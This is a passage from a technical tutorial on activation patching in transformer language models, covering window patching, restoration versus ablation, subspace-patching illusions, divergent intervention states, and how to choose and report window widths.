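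If clean states give an R of 0.62 and Cairo states give 0.50, only 0.12 of the 0.62 depends on the patched states being about the Eiffel Tower. An R near 0 for the Cairo states would be much better evidence that the clean states supply the answer. The researcher can also check the logit of "Cairo". A rise would show that the window transfers the answer from whichever prompt supplies the states.

Labiosa and colleagues used random noise as a baseline in their study of typos. States from another ordinary prompt are probably a fairer comparison, because the model produced them itself. It's best to use several unrelated prompts, since any one may happen to favour Paris or Rome.

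### Two measures and two directions

If a window's effect is larger than the sum of its layers' effects when measured in probabilities, the researcher should repeat the comparison in logit differences. Logit differences, however, don't capture anything that affects both answers equally. Zhang and Nanda see this as an advantage in the names task, because a head that raises the logit of every name doesn't help the model choose between two of them. But that head matters if the question is how the model comes to answer with a name at all, and the logit difference wouldn't show its effect.

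The researcher also has to ablate the window to find out whether the unpatched model relies on it. Restoring a window might recover 0.62 of the gap while ablating it loses only 0.05, if the rest of the model performs almost as well without it.

How far the two directions agree varies a great deal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their average effect under restoration and under ablation, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order:

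| Task | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to a singular or plural subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Pronouns and gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.60 |
| Names task, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Names task, with the same kind of corruption | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts differ very little, such as when only one word changes from singular to plural. These results are for single heads, but they give little reason to assume that a window's restoration effect predicts its ablation effect.

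Artificial test models may make patching look more reliable than it is. Researchers often check their methods on transformers built with Tracr, which turns a short program into model weights, so the right explanation is already known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction between any tested component and the rest of the network. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so most effects add. A window method could therefore pass tests on Tracr models and still give misleading results in a trained model.

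### Can a patch create its own effect?

A patch might also work by putting the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers replace only part of an activation vector. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes the vector's component in that direction and leaves the rest:

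patched = original + (p(source) − p(original)) × v

Here p is the component along v in each run. In their smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. The output always equals x. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run with input 5:

| Replaced | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
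|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is 0 for every input, though changing it would change the output. Patching along the direction between them uses the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2. This changes the output as if the researcher had found where the network stores x, even though the network normally uses unit 3.

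Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts from the names task that differ only in the order of the two opening names, and patched at the last token in layer 8:

| Replaced | Average fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
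| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the model favours the other name on average. Replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Such directions exist even when the MLP has random weights, so its position in the network seems to matter more than what it has learned.

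ROME edits a fact by changing one MLP. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing the MLP's activity along one suitable direction. This could explain why edits work in layers that don't store the fact.

### The reply, and what applies to whole states

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They point out that in the small network, the direction along unit 3, which everyone accepts as correct, fails the same test as the suspicious one. If the researcher removes the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. So losing much of the effect in this way is not enough to show that a direction is spurious.

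They also consider the experimental evidence weak. The direction in GPT-2 small's MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction could just produce one particular answer.

The reply weakens the test that removes the ignored part, but it doesn't account for the result with random weights or the difference between patching one direction and patching the whole MLP. Window studies can avoid most of this dispute by replacing whole states, because the parts of each vector then stay together as they were in the clean run. Replacing units 1 and 2 completely in the small network has no effect, as it should. Makelov and colleagues note that patching an entire component can't separate parts of it that normally cancel out.

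Wu and colleagues correctly argue that whole-state patches also change directions that the next computation ignores. But replacing those directions along with the rest of the vector can't affect the output if nothing uses them.

A window can still separate layers that cancel each other. Suppose that in the clean run, layer 13 adds 3 units towards "Paris" and layer 14 subtracts 3, while in the corrupted run neither adds anything. Both respond to an earlier layer but not to each other. Restoring layers 10 to 13 brings back layer 13's 3 units but not layer 14's subtraction, so the window shows an effect even though the two layers together contribute nothing in the clean run. Extending the window to layer 14 removes the effect. Moving each end of a window by one layer is a quick check for this problem.

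### Unusual combinations of ordinary states

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when interventions produce states outside a model's normal range, which they call divergent. For example, if the normal range is all points within a distance of 1 of (0, 0), it includes both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0) and therefore outside the range.

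Grant and colleagues tested three other methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, reconstructing states with sparse autoencoders, and patching learned directions. All three produced states that differed from the model's normal states by more than normal states differ from one another. Grant and colleagues didn't measure windows of whole states, but the same problem can arise there in a different form.

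If the researcher restores only MLP outputs, the residual stream adds these clean outputs to corrupted attention outputs and earlier corrupted contributions. Ordinary prompts may never produce the resulting sum. Restoring residual states avoids this at the patched position because the whole vector comes from the clean run. Later tokens may still receive clean information from that position and corrupted information from another, which might not happen in normal use.

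Divergence that has no effect on the later part of the network doesn't undermine a claim about the network's output, though it may undermine a claim about what happens inside the network. Grant and colleagues therefore say that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

A patch can appear to confirm the wrong mechanism. In one of their examples, a small network recognises class A through either of two hidden units, while a third unit is inactive for all ordinary examples of both classes. Adding the average difference between the classes turns both examples of class B into class A, as intended, but in one of them only the third unit carries the effect. The output alone does not show that the network used a normally inactive route.

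The problem can also appear only when the context changes. An extended version of this network classifies the patched example as class A when a context value is below 0.75 and as a third class when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, it would choose the third class only when the value is above 1. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence that affects the later part of the network and testing the same intervention in different contexts. They also warn that making states less divergent reduces the risk of activating hidden routes but doesn't remove it.

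Before treating a partial R as a measure of normal processing, a window study could compare the activations after the patch with those in ordinary runs, especially in the components that carry the effect to the output. Zhang and Nanda made this comparison for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. In clean runs, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When noise corrupted the prompt, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers nearly brought back the normal pattern when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping names, but not when it had been corrupted with noise.

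### Choosing and reporting the width

Wide windows are more likely to include all the layers that an effect requires, but they reveal less about where those layers are. These figures are for a model with 28 layers:

| Width | Possible windows | Windows that don't overlap | Share of the model in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 4% |
| 2 | 27 | 14 | 7% |
| 4 | 25 | 7 | 14% |
| 8 | 21 | 3 | 29% |

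Only three windows of eight layers fit in the model without overlapping. Plotting all 21 possible windows doesn't restore the lost resolution, because they overlap so much.

Comparing several window widths helps narrow down which layers matter. If an effect requires k neighbouring layers and appears only when the window contains all of them, a window of width w shows the effect at w − k + 1 positions, except near the ends of the model. One strong layer therefore produces four high values in a row with a width of four, and eight with a width of eight. If a four-layer window gives only three high values, the effect probably requires two layers, and these are the two that all three windows share. Real curves are rarely this clean, but a plateau that grows by one position with each layer added to the window suggests that the important range is narrower than the window.

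After testing single layers, it seems sensible to try windows of two and four layers, and stop when a wider window adds little. The four widths in the table give 101 windows in total, so one could show the largest effect by chance. To guard against this, the researcher should choose the window on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, as Niu and colleagues did for their reset experiment.

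A useful description of a window result includes:

- the first and last layer of the window, not just its centre, and any windows shortened at the ends of the model
- the type of state replaced, the token positions and the direction of the patch
- how the researcher corrupted the prompts, and how many there were
- the clean, corrupted and patched values as well as R
- the effects of the single layers, and their sum if the window replaces component outputs
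- the results for the other widths tried, including those that showed nothing

The wording of a claim should also match the test. "Restoring the MLP outputs of layers 10 to 13 recovered 62% of the logit difference" describes the result. "Layers 10 to 13 jointly compute the answer" needs more evidence. Restoring any one of the layers alone should have only a small effect, even when the other layers' outputs are held fixed. Leaving any of the four out of the window should clearly reduce the effect, and patching in unrelated states should have a much weaker effect. Even then, only ablation could show whether the model needs these layers.
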